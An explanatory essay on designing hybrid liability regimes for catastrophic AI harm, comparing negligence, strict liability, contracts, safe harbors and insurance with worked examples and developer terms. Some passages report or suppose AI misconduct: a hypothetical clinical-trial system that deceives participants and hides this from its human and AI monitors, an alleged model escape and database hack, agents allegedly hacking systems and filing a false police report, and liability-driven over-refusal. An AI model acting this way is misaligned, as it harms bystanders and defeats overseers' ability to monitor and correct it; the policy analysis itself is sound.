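# Combining technical standards with liability law for catastrophic AI harms: how to design and judge a hybrid regime

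## The problem and the three kinds of law involved

Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. It covers developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), but an AI catastrophe could do more damage than any developer could pay for. One proposed answer is a hybrid regime, a legal arrangement that ties liability, immunity or insurance to meeting a technical standard. A technical standard is a written set of tests, safeguards and procedures against which someone can check a developer. A developer that meets the standard might, for instance, gain protection from certain lawsuits.

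Catastrophic harm means harm above a stated threshold of deaths, injuries or monetary damage, from causes that a statute or proposal names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such causes in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus for a stock-market listing, which it filed on October 26, 2026. The company warned investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks, and that models could act against their users' intent, for example by gaining access to other people's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

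### Tort, contract and regulation

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, by the AI policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, defines liability as the assignment of responsibility for harms. The hybrid idea owes much to this two-part essay. Tort, contract and regulation all assign responsibility, and they differ mainly in who writes the duty and when it is enforced.

Negligence, one of the two main forms of tort, is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge what care was reasonable by asking what a reasonable person would have done. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the AI company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and does serious property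 damage. To win, the owners of those machines would have to show that the company's precautions fell short of reasonable care. They would not need to be its customers, because the company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however much care it took. In Ball's example, a neighbor's dog gets through the fence and damages a car, and the neighbor pays no matter how good the fence was. American courts apply the same rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for treating frontier AI development the same way. The owners of the infected machines would then have to prove their damage and its cause, but not that the company was careless. But courts are slow to add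 activities to the list, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so a plaintiff today should expect to have to prove negligence.

Either form of liability is meant to change behavior as well as transfer money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors using punitive damages to address catastrophic risk, gave an everyday example in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Drivers who must pay for the harm when they hit someone have a reason to skip unnecessary trips, slow down and stop texting. This works best when the harm is concentrated. For pollution, which does a little harm to many people, Weil thought a tax might work better than lawsuits.

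A contract assigns responsibility by agreement, before anything has gone wrong. Software companies mostly use contracts to refuse responsibility. They offer their products "as-is", disclaim all liability, and give the customer little or no power to negotiate. A contract can also include an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover losses the other may suffer. Ball wrote in the second half of his essay, also in Hyperdimensional, that cloud-computing companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses of their services, often from their own funds. AI developers make such promises too. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit.

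Regulation by standard sets duties in advance. A legislature or agency writes safety requirements, officials monitor compliance, and a company that falls short faces a penalty even if nobody has been harmed. Licensing is a stricter version in which a company must get permission before it develops or releases certain models. Regulation has a clear advantage over tort law in dealing with AI election interference. A model that spreads falsehoods on a large scale during a campaign may cause no bodily injury or property damage, which leaves little basis for a tort claim, but a rule can require developers to take precautions against that use.

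Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one, but they acknowledge its weaknesses. Officials know less about the technology than the companies do, rules can fall behind it, and one central agency may be easier to lobby than courts spread over many states.

### Why a catastrophe strains tort and contract

A court can collect from a company only what the company has. Damages beyond that amount don't reach the victims, and the prospect of owing them gives managers no further reason to prevent harm. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages a court would award "judgment-proof".

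Great wealth raises the limit but does not remove it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had total assets of $147.4 billion on June 30, 2026, including $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Shareholders have more to lose than the assets on the balance sheet, since media reports cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* put the company's possible valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

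For illustration, suppose the owners of an AI developer can lose at most $1.5 trillion, and one kind of accident would do $15 trillion of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm to the world is $1.5 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $150 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $500 million a year would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

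Smaller firms reach the limit much sooner. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company and Google had earlier settled several suits by families who said that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, its owner estimated its assets at between $50 million and $100 million and hoped to use the bankruptcy to settle all remaining legal claims together. Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing and staff. Anyone with a claim against it must now seek payment from a small pool of assets.

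Insurance could increase the money available to pay claims, but the market is thin. Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that it might face "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list risks generously in a prospectus, so this is a warning rather than an estimate. But insurers are also limiting their exposure. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

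A more basic problem with contract is that most victims of a catastrophe would never have signed one. Several readers raised this in replies to Ball's essay at Hyperdimensional. One noted that there is no "privity", or contractual tie, between a developer and a third party whom its system hurts. Another added that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract, so the tort question comes first anyway. Ball answered that contracts can help with some harm to third parties, and his scheme allows clauses that compensate them, but he agreed that contract is inadequate for catastrophic harm.

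Pending lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University show the position of such strangers, though on a scale far below catastrophe. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over the chatbot's alleged part in the attack. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss some of the suits, arguing that established law does not recognize the claims. If the court agrees, these families cannot seek payment under a contract instead, because they have none with OpenAI.

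A tort suit for damages can begin only after an injury, and the final judgment can come several years or even decades after the claim is filed. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts get few chances to define reasonable care for an AI developer. Judges have also sometimes limited liability for very large harms because they thought "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, even though tort law is meant to deter those harms.

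Lawyers questioned for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* in September 2026 doubted that anyone could sue over an AI disaster before it happened. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a California court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a halt to frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has yet tested those allegations. The plaintiffs want to prevent harm and are not seeking compensation, and they sued under a California unfair competition statute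 instead of negligence law.

### Where the hybrid idea comes from

The Foundation for American Innovation dates the first part of Ball's essay February 20, 2025, and he published the second part a week later. He had followed the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on AI developers' liability that came close to becoming law, and he thought both sides misunderstood existing liability law. In Part I, he recounts how American judges and scholars extended strict liability to consumer products in the mid-20th century, hoping that manufacturers would compete on safety. He considers the result a failure but concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved. In Part II, he sets out three options for AI.

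One option is to keep the status quo, in which software companies mostly escape liability, and to fight every bill that would end it. Ball rates this the riskiest course for the industry. Judges built the modern liability system largely without legislatures, and they could extend it to AI the same way, whatever lobbyists achieve in the fifty state legislatures.

Another is a compromise, which he sketches in two versions. In the first, developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for firm limits on liability or a safe harbor, which is a rule that protects a party from specified claims if it meets stated conditions. The regulator could be a public agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers. In the second, companies or a standards body could write down best practices, and a developer that met them would in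 effect have a safe harbor. A developer that preferred its own methods could still sell its products and rely on its insurance.

The last option is to build something new. Ball proposes a system of contracts that AI programs would negotiate, with participating companies shielded from tort claims. He says this would not suit a disaster such as an accidental pandemic that began in a drug company's AI-assisted research. He thinks liability alone would not suit it either, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. For these disasters he suggests either collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or contracts for ordinary harm combined with one of the compromises, with "technical standards narrowly tailored to catastrophic risk mitigation". The hybrid regime is based on that combination, which Ball developed in April 2025 into a framework for licensing private standard-setters.

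Nine months before Ball's proposal, van der Merwe and colleagues considered "conditional liability shields", which make a company immune if it adheres to certain regulations or standards. They were wary because a shielded company has less reason to do more than the standard requires, and because safety practice could become fixed at whatever the first standard set out. Ball's version narrows the standard to catastrophic risk and leaves everyday harm to other law.

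The sharpest criticism came from a reader who objected to the word "compromise". Under existing negligence law, a company can already cite industry standards as evidence of its care, but the jury is free to disagree. A safe harbor removes that freedom. The reader asked why a group with money at stake should conclusively set its own duty of care before anyone has seen the standard. Ball had argued earlier in the exchange that random judges and juries should not decide such technical matters, and that a wide empirical literature casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies careful at all. The reader was also somewhat skeptical that negligence law manages extreme risks well, and found a standard with public oversight much more attractive. They therefore disagree less than it appears, mostly about who writes the standard and how much a court must defer to it.

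### Five tests and six decisions

These disputes mix several questions that a drafter would do better to separate. The deterrence question is whether a developer has reason to take every precaution worth its cost. Fear of negligence suits may undermine deterrence by discouraging a company from investigating its own model, because the records could later help a plaintiff. The compensation question is whether victims, including those with no relationship to the developer, receive the money they are owed within a reasonable time.

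A regime is accurate if its burden falls on careless developers and spares careful ones. As a warning, Ball cites a San Francisco jury that awarded a groundskeeper and his lawyers $289 million over the weedkiller Roundup, although the Environmental Protection Agency rated the product an unlikely carcinogen. Appeals cut the award to $21 million. Whichever was right, the jury and the expert regulator reached opposite conclusions. Experts may not settle AI cases either, because many leading researchers have close ties to the developers that would be on trial.

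The fourth test is how much a regime burdens useful activity. Ball reports that medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that many vaccine makers closed or left the American market. But much of his evidence concerns strict liability, so it is weaker evidence against negligence. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, argues in separate work that negligence suits AI better than the alternatives, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

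The last consideration is how well each kind of law keeps up with the technology. Negligence is flexible because a court judges each case on its facts, but the judgment may come long after the model in question is obsolete. A written standard establishes what is required sooner, but it then gradually becomes outdated.

No regime does best on all five criteria. Strict liability compensates victims well until the money runs out, but it may drive out useful work. A generous safe harbor protects that work but can leave victims with nothing. Before choosing a regime, a drafter needs to know how far tort and contract law reach on their own. The drafter then makes six decisions in order, because each one limits the next.

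1. Coverage: which harms count as catastrophic, which developers fall under the regime, and whether it extends to harm that customers do with a model as well as to accidents in the developer's own testing.
2. Standard: which tests, safeguards and procedures a developer must have in place.
3. Checker: who writes the standard and who verifies compliance, whether a public agency, an industry group or a private body that government recognizes for the purpose.
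4. Legal effect: what compliance is worth in court. It could bring a safe harbor, or a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the other side disproves it, or it could remain one piece of evidence among others.
5. Money: who pays when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up liability rules and compulsory insurance for American nuclear power, is the usual precedent.
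6. Jurisdiction: whether a state or the federal government enacts the regime, whether federal law displaces state law, and what happens to victims abroad.

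## Check first what tort law would do alone

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into the computers that control a region's water supply. Several hundred people fall ill, and local hotels and restaurants lose a month's business. The gang vanishes, so the victims sue the model's developer. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them harm for which a court can award money.

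A 2024 RAND Corporation primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey examined claims like this. Its summary, quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), covers developers whose models cause large-scale harm and those whose models other people use to cause it. The subject was largely hypothetical then, and most of the important lawsuits came later. Ramakrishnan takes them into account in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and concludes that negligence is still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

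Products liability, the law on defective goods, might also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts treat models as products, this law covers only goods that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that only the developer's staff used or one that an attacker stole.

### Following the claim through court

The hotels and restaurants would probably lose at the first step, which is showing that the developer owed them a duty. Courts recognize a general duty to avoid causing physical injury, but they impose a duty to avoid purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Most businesses that lost only revenue could recover nothing, however careless the developer was. This gap matters for catastrophic harm because a large cyberattack could cost an economy billions of dollars without injuring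 anyone or damaging property.

The people who fell ill have a stronger claim, but a judge could still end it with a "no-duty" ruling, which rejects a whole category of claims for public policy reasons. For example, courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licenses. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that only specific applications of AI should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to exempt developers from all liability for misuse, although he accepts that judges may need to limit the duty of care in many such cases.

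To prove breach, the victims must show what a careful developer would have done differently. It might have trained the model to refuse such requests, monitored accounts for signs of an attack, or given water companies early access so that they could repair their systems before the public release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released powerful models to selected users first, so a developer would struggle to argue that early access is impractical. But most of the evidence will be in the developer's files. In a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenage user of ChatGPT, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release a model before Google released its own. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

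Ramakrishnan wants courts to make breach easier to prove when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. A jury could then infer negligence from the model's behavior alone. This "behavioral malfunction doctrine" would help someone whom a model attacked without being told to. It would help the water company's customers less. If the gang disguised its purpose and asked a series of innocent-looking questions, a model that answered them did not obviously malfunction.

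Causation has two parts. The victims must first show that the attack would have failed if the developer had taken care. This becomes harder as more models become capable of helping with such an attack, because the gang could have used another one. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking ability of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

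The victims must also show proximate cause, meaning that the harm is connected closely enough with the developer's carelessness. The developer can point to the crime that came in between, but this is a limited defense because courts generally ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the crime. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse a hotel that gave master keys to strangers. Developers have made foresight easier to prove by publishing tests for these dangers. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

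The lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting raise the question of whether an AI developer is liable when someone else's crime directly causes the harm. So does a suit over a man who killed his mother, which alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. None of these suits involves a professional attacker who set out to deceive the model. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) illustrates the limits of liability with two examples. If terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of a model that Meta had released openly, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if the release instead helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI hurried out a dangerous system in response, no court would hold Meta liable for the harm that system caused.

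People who meet all these requirements can recover their medical costs, lost earnings and damages for suffering. Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter, generally require proof of malice or recklessness. A large developer could pay for a few hundred illnesses but not for a few hundred thousand deaths.

### Negligence or strict liability

Weil favors strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove breach. He argues that a developer would then have to count the harm it may do to others as one of its own costs, and would go ahead only if the benefits were larger. Courts' work would also be easier, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. His most distinctive argument is that strict liability encourages safety research. Under negligence, a developer need only adopt well-established precautions,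 but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. The precautions that matter most may not have been invented yet, and a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for them.

Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the wallet's owner for having taught the thief to code. The rule would also affect how freely a developer lets its model answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers help many people, who pay the developer little or nothing extra for them, but a single user who misuses the information could cost it a fortune. The developer would therefore make the model refuse far too often.

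Weil answers that governments should subsidize the useful work and still charge developers for the harm. But a grant to the company as a whole would not change its incentive to refuse a particular request, because it would keep the grant either way and refusing would still avoid the liability. As Ramakrishnan says, only a subsidy for specific capabilities in specific circumstances would work, and no legislature is likely to create one. His argument is stronger than Weil's for everyday uses, but it is less persuasive for a capability such as designing new pathogens, where society loses much less if the model refuses.

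A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities. Two existing doctrines make this rule hard for courts to adopt. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous items and not to those who sell them, reasoning that a gun's danger comes from its misuse. The most recent *Restatement* also excludes activities in common usage, which may soon include developing models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could override both doctrines. Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes a statute that would let victims bring strict liability claims against frontier developers, in addition to the claims they already have. It would also allow class actions and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

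Legislation would not make the line easier to draw. If a statute covered models that can attack critical infrastructure without human help, its drafters would still have to decide whether to cover a model that can only find weaknesses in sophisticated software, or one that finds them in simple software. Defenders need the same skills to repair their systems. Ramakrishnan thinks any sensible answer would depend on weighing the risks of a release against its benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases.

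The two scholars also disagree about accidents that no known precaution could have prevented. Weil believes a negligence claim would fail in such cases because the court could not name a reasonable step the developer had failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury might well punish a developer that admitted to releasing a model it could not control.

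Negligence suits discourage developers from investigating their own models, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them. Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. The findings would be less damaging if fault no longer mattered, but they could still help a plaintiff show recklessness and win punitive damages. For this reason Ramakrishnan, although he defends negligence, considers tort law inadequate by itself. He calls for regulation under which government bodies or neutral experts would make sure that developers investigate and reduce their risks.

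### When the developer cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of defendants who cannot pay. Suppose a company spends *x* on safety, the chance of an accident is then *p(x)*, and the accident would do harm *L*. Society is best off when the company minimizes *x + p(x)L*. Strict liability gives it a reason to do so, but only if it can pay *L*. If its assets are worth a smaller amount *A*, the most it can lose is *A*, so it minimizes *x + p(x)A* and spends too little on safety. It also has too much reason to engage in dangerous activities and too little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid.

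Negligence reduces the problem because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Taking the last bit of care the law requires removes the whole risk of being bankrupted by liability, while extra care under strict liability only makes bankruptcy a little less likely. A company may therefore take due care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm it could do.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The risk is 2% without safeguards, and the developer can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

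| Safety program | Cost of program | Risk of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

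The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive program. The arithmetic supports this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one. If courts required the advanced program and judged every case correctly, the developer would comply, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic program. If they required the comprehensive program, compliance would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. It would need about $30 billion in assets for compliance to be the better choice, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

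Anthropic, with total assets of $147.4 billion, would choose the comprehensive program under either rule. A company worth $100 million would buy no safeguards. But real courts make mistakes, and managers don't always calculate like this. Ramakrishnan adds a practical point in favor of negligence. Under that rule, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following the best safety practices offers some protection against ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

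Shavell also compared liability with regulation in two 1984 articles. He argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and that it usually costs less to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm, or when they might escape suit because victims cannot prove who caused it. Frontier AI developers have the better information, which favors liability, but they could not pay for the largest accidents, and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Shavell concluded that combining the two is generally best. Because liability gives companies a reason to exceed the regulatory standard, officials can set it lower than they would if regulation were the only control.

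### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would instead keep tort law at the center. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he aims to impose the expected liability for catastrophes earlier, in near-miss cases that a defendant can afford. In a near miss, a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans and from a second AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill. The system plainly did not do what its operators wanted, and they had no good reason to be confident that its failure would be this limited.

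Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensation. Suppose the jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. They would not have to prove malice or recklessness. He thinks state courts already have the power to drop that requirement, even in cases of ordinary negligence, and that a legislature could also do it.

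This calculation assumes that a near miss is certain to occur and lead to a successful lawsuit, so the developer pays the full $2 billion. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer's expected payment is only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To restore the incentive, a court would have to divide the award by that probability, which would raise it to $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant. At a probability of one in a thousand, the award would be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Even a company with Anthropic's assets could pay the adjusted award only if the probability was above about 1.4%. The method therefore works best for dangers that produce frequent near misses and awards the developer can pay.

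Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if developers and their insurers can be confident that no such warning will come. A system that concealed its aims until it could do enormous harm would produce no near misses, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. His view gained some support in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's database. But one incident is not enough to establish that the worst systems would also produce near misses.

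A developer might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil called this a potential problem and proposed allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the clinical trial, training the system to be honest would reduce both risks, while merely barring it from recruiting patients would prevent only the smaller harm. The restriction is sensible, but it gives the jury another difficult quantity to estimate.

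The constitutional obstacle may be more serious. Weil's award is 200 times the participants' compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the United States Supreme Court struck down an award 145 times the compensatory damages and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process. Weil concedes that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples but notes that some precedents support them. One is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential losses considered in *TXO* were the plaintiff's, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case. A statute could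 not change these limits, though it could abolish the malice requirement.

The punitive damages also depend on the 0.2% probability, which no established method could verify. If the jury had settled on 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk must estimate its size, at least implicitly, including a regulator deciding how strict to be. A jury would have more to go on than the regulator, because it would have seen how a particular system failed and heard experts from both sides. This is true, but an official can justify an inexpensive safeguard with a very rough estimate, whereas a jury must name a sum, and a tenfold error in the probability becomes a tenfold error in the award.

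By February 2026, Weil's framework combined these awards with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). He also accepts that private lawsuits cannot make a developer able to resist hackers working for a foreign state, and that some regulation and direct government help may be necessary against that threat.

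### Ball's objections to relying on the courts

Dean Ball (2025) doubts that the tort system deserves such a central place. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that by the 1980s uncertainty about liability had caused a panic in the insurance market. Makers of aircraft and sports equipment, day-care providers and even town governments found insurance unaffordable or could not get it at all. He also notes that courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. If that happens with AI, a developer will struggle to work out what a given precaution is worth.

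Critics sometimes call tort law a lottery in which a sympathetic victim can collect from a company that had little to do with the injury. They also worry that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. In the water attack, the victims sued the developer because the gang was gone. The best answer to this worry comes from a reader's reply to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Somebody has to bear the loss, and if a careless developer doesn't, an innocent bystander will, even though the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily. This argument supports negligence liability, where a careful developer can win the case, but not strict liability, where a careful developer pays too.

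Ball's most concrete complaint is that, by most estimates, victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort litigation, and the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. Under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal scheme that pays injured people without an ordinary lawsuit, the share is about 85%. The same reader argued that high legal costs usually hurt the injured person more than the company, and that they are a reason to make lawsuits cheaper.

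The comparison also concerns compensation more than deterrence. A developer that loses $100 million has the same reason to be careful whether its victims receive $50 million or $85 million. A flat tax on each dose funds the vaccine program, so a careless manufacturer contributes no more per dose than a careful one. A similar fund for AI could pay victims faster, but something else would have to give developers a reason to be careful.

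Ball's broadest objection is that advanced AI will be a foundation for the rest of the economy. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he compares it with railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet, and says the United States eliminated or severely limited each industry's tort liability for what customers did with the service. The comparison is strongest for ordinary misuse, such as a fraudster using a model to polish e-mails. It is weaker when a model supplies expertise that an attacker lacks, which a telephone line never does. Ball also says that the country pursued federal legal standards in all four industries and that providers could still be sued under various statutes. His examples are therefore better precedents for granting immunity in exchange for regulation than for granting immunity alone.

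## Check what contract would do alone

If the gang that attacked the water supply used an ordinary account, it had to accept the developer's terms of service. The people who fell ill did not agree to those terms, and most had probably never dealt with the developer. Contracts divide losses in advance, which would avoid many of the problems Ball sees in the courts, but they bind only the people who agree to them. Developers' current contracts also leave most losses with the customer.

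### How developers' contracts divide losses today

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 apply to business customers, while OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals. Both companies offer their services "as is", and their main terms are similar.

| | Anthropic, businesses | OpenAI, businesses | OpenAI, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service will match its documentation | None |
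| Most the developer will pay | Fees from the previous 12 months, except under an indemnity | Fees from the previous 12 months, except under an indemnity or for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Payments from the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claims the developer will cover for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Claims the customer must cover for the developer | Those about the customer's data or prohibited uses | Those about the customer's content, its applications or prohibited uses | For business users, any arising from their use |

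OpenAI's later business terms, dated January 1, 2026, keep the same exceptions to the cap, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

Suppose a hospital pays Anthropic $200,000 a year for an AI agent that manages appointments. The agent deletes thousands of patients' records, and the hospital loses $10 million. The hospital could recover at most $200,000, even if it proved that Anthropic was negligent, because the contract's liability cap expressly covers tort claims. It might get much less, since Anthropic also excludes lost revenue, lost data and other indirect losses. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. Under OpenAI's agreement, the cap would not apply if the hospital proved gross negligence, which means carelessness much worse than ordinary negligence.

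The companies are more generous about intellectual property. If a publisher sued the hospital because a model had copied the publisher's work, Anthropic would defend the hospital and pay any judgment, with no cap. But the indemnity has many exclusions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, list six for its equivalent indemnity. For example, a customer loses protection if it should have known the output was infringing, combined the output with another company's product, or switched off or ignored OpenAI's safety features. The exclusion for safety features resembles a small, private hybrid regime, because legal protection depends on using particular safeguards.

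Neither company's standard indemnity would help the hospital if the agent injured a patient. In many cases the customer must indemnify the developer instead. If the hospital built its own application on an OpenAI model and a patient sued OpenAI over that application, the hospital would have to reimburse OpenAI, even if the hospital had followed all the rules. OpenAI also makes users responsible for whatever its agents do on their behalf.

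The patient can still sue OpenAI despite these clauses, which only let OpenAI recover the money from its customer afterward. The clauses are therefore worth no more than the customer can pay, and a promise from the gang would be worth nothing. For smaller accidents, though, a solvent customer would absorb the cost, and the developer would have less reason to prevent such accidents.

### Ball's alternative

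Ball's proposal at Hyperdimensional would replace these take-it-or-leave-it contracts with contracts written for each business's particular use of an AI agent. The developer's AI system would draft the contract, and the customer's own AI system could review it and bargain over the terms. The two systems could do this quickly enough to make separate negotiations practical.

The price of risk would depend on the activity. Other AI systems, acting as actuaries and economists, would estimate what could go wrong and how much it might cost. In Ball's example, an agent that handles a florist's orders can do little damage, so the developer might promise to cover millions of dollars beyond what the florist's insurance would normally pay. The developer would accept much less of the risk for a hospital, which would then have to buy more insurance, supervise the agent more closely or do without it.

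The systems would also estimate the chance of harm to people outside the contract, and could add a clause to compensate them. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they already do for insurance policies. Private bodies, including automated ones, could review the contracts and settle disputes, with ordinary courts available if necessary. In return for taking part, developers would be shielded from tort claims.

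One reader of the essay doubted that courts would enforce contracts negotiated by AI systems, especially contracts that protected companies from ordinary liability. Ball agreed in the comments at Hyperdimensional that his system would definitely need a statute.

It would also need reliable information about the models. Ball would require developers to publish basic facts about each model's training, reliability, security and test results. He would also like a large group of independent evaluators to test models for particular uses. Evidence of how well a model diagnoses patients would be more helpful than a law against irresponsible use to a doctor who wants to know whether using the model for diagnosis risks a malpractice suit.

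For ordinary business losses, the proposal has advantages. A customer would know in advance what it would receive if the agent failed. Many states limit tort damages, so a contract could pay more than a lawsuit. Legislators would regulate contracts instead of AI models, and courts understand contracts better. Developers might compete by offering better terms.

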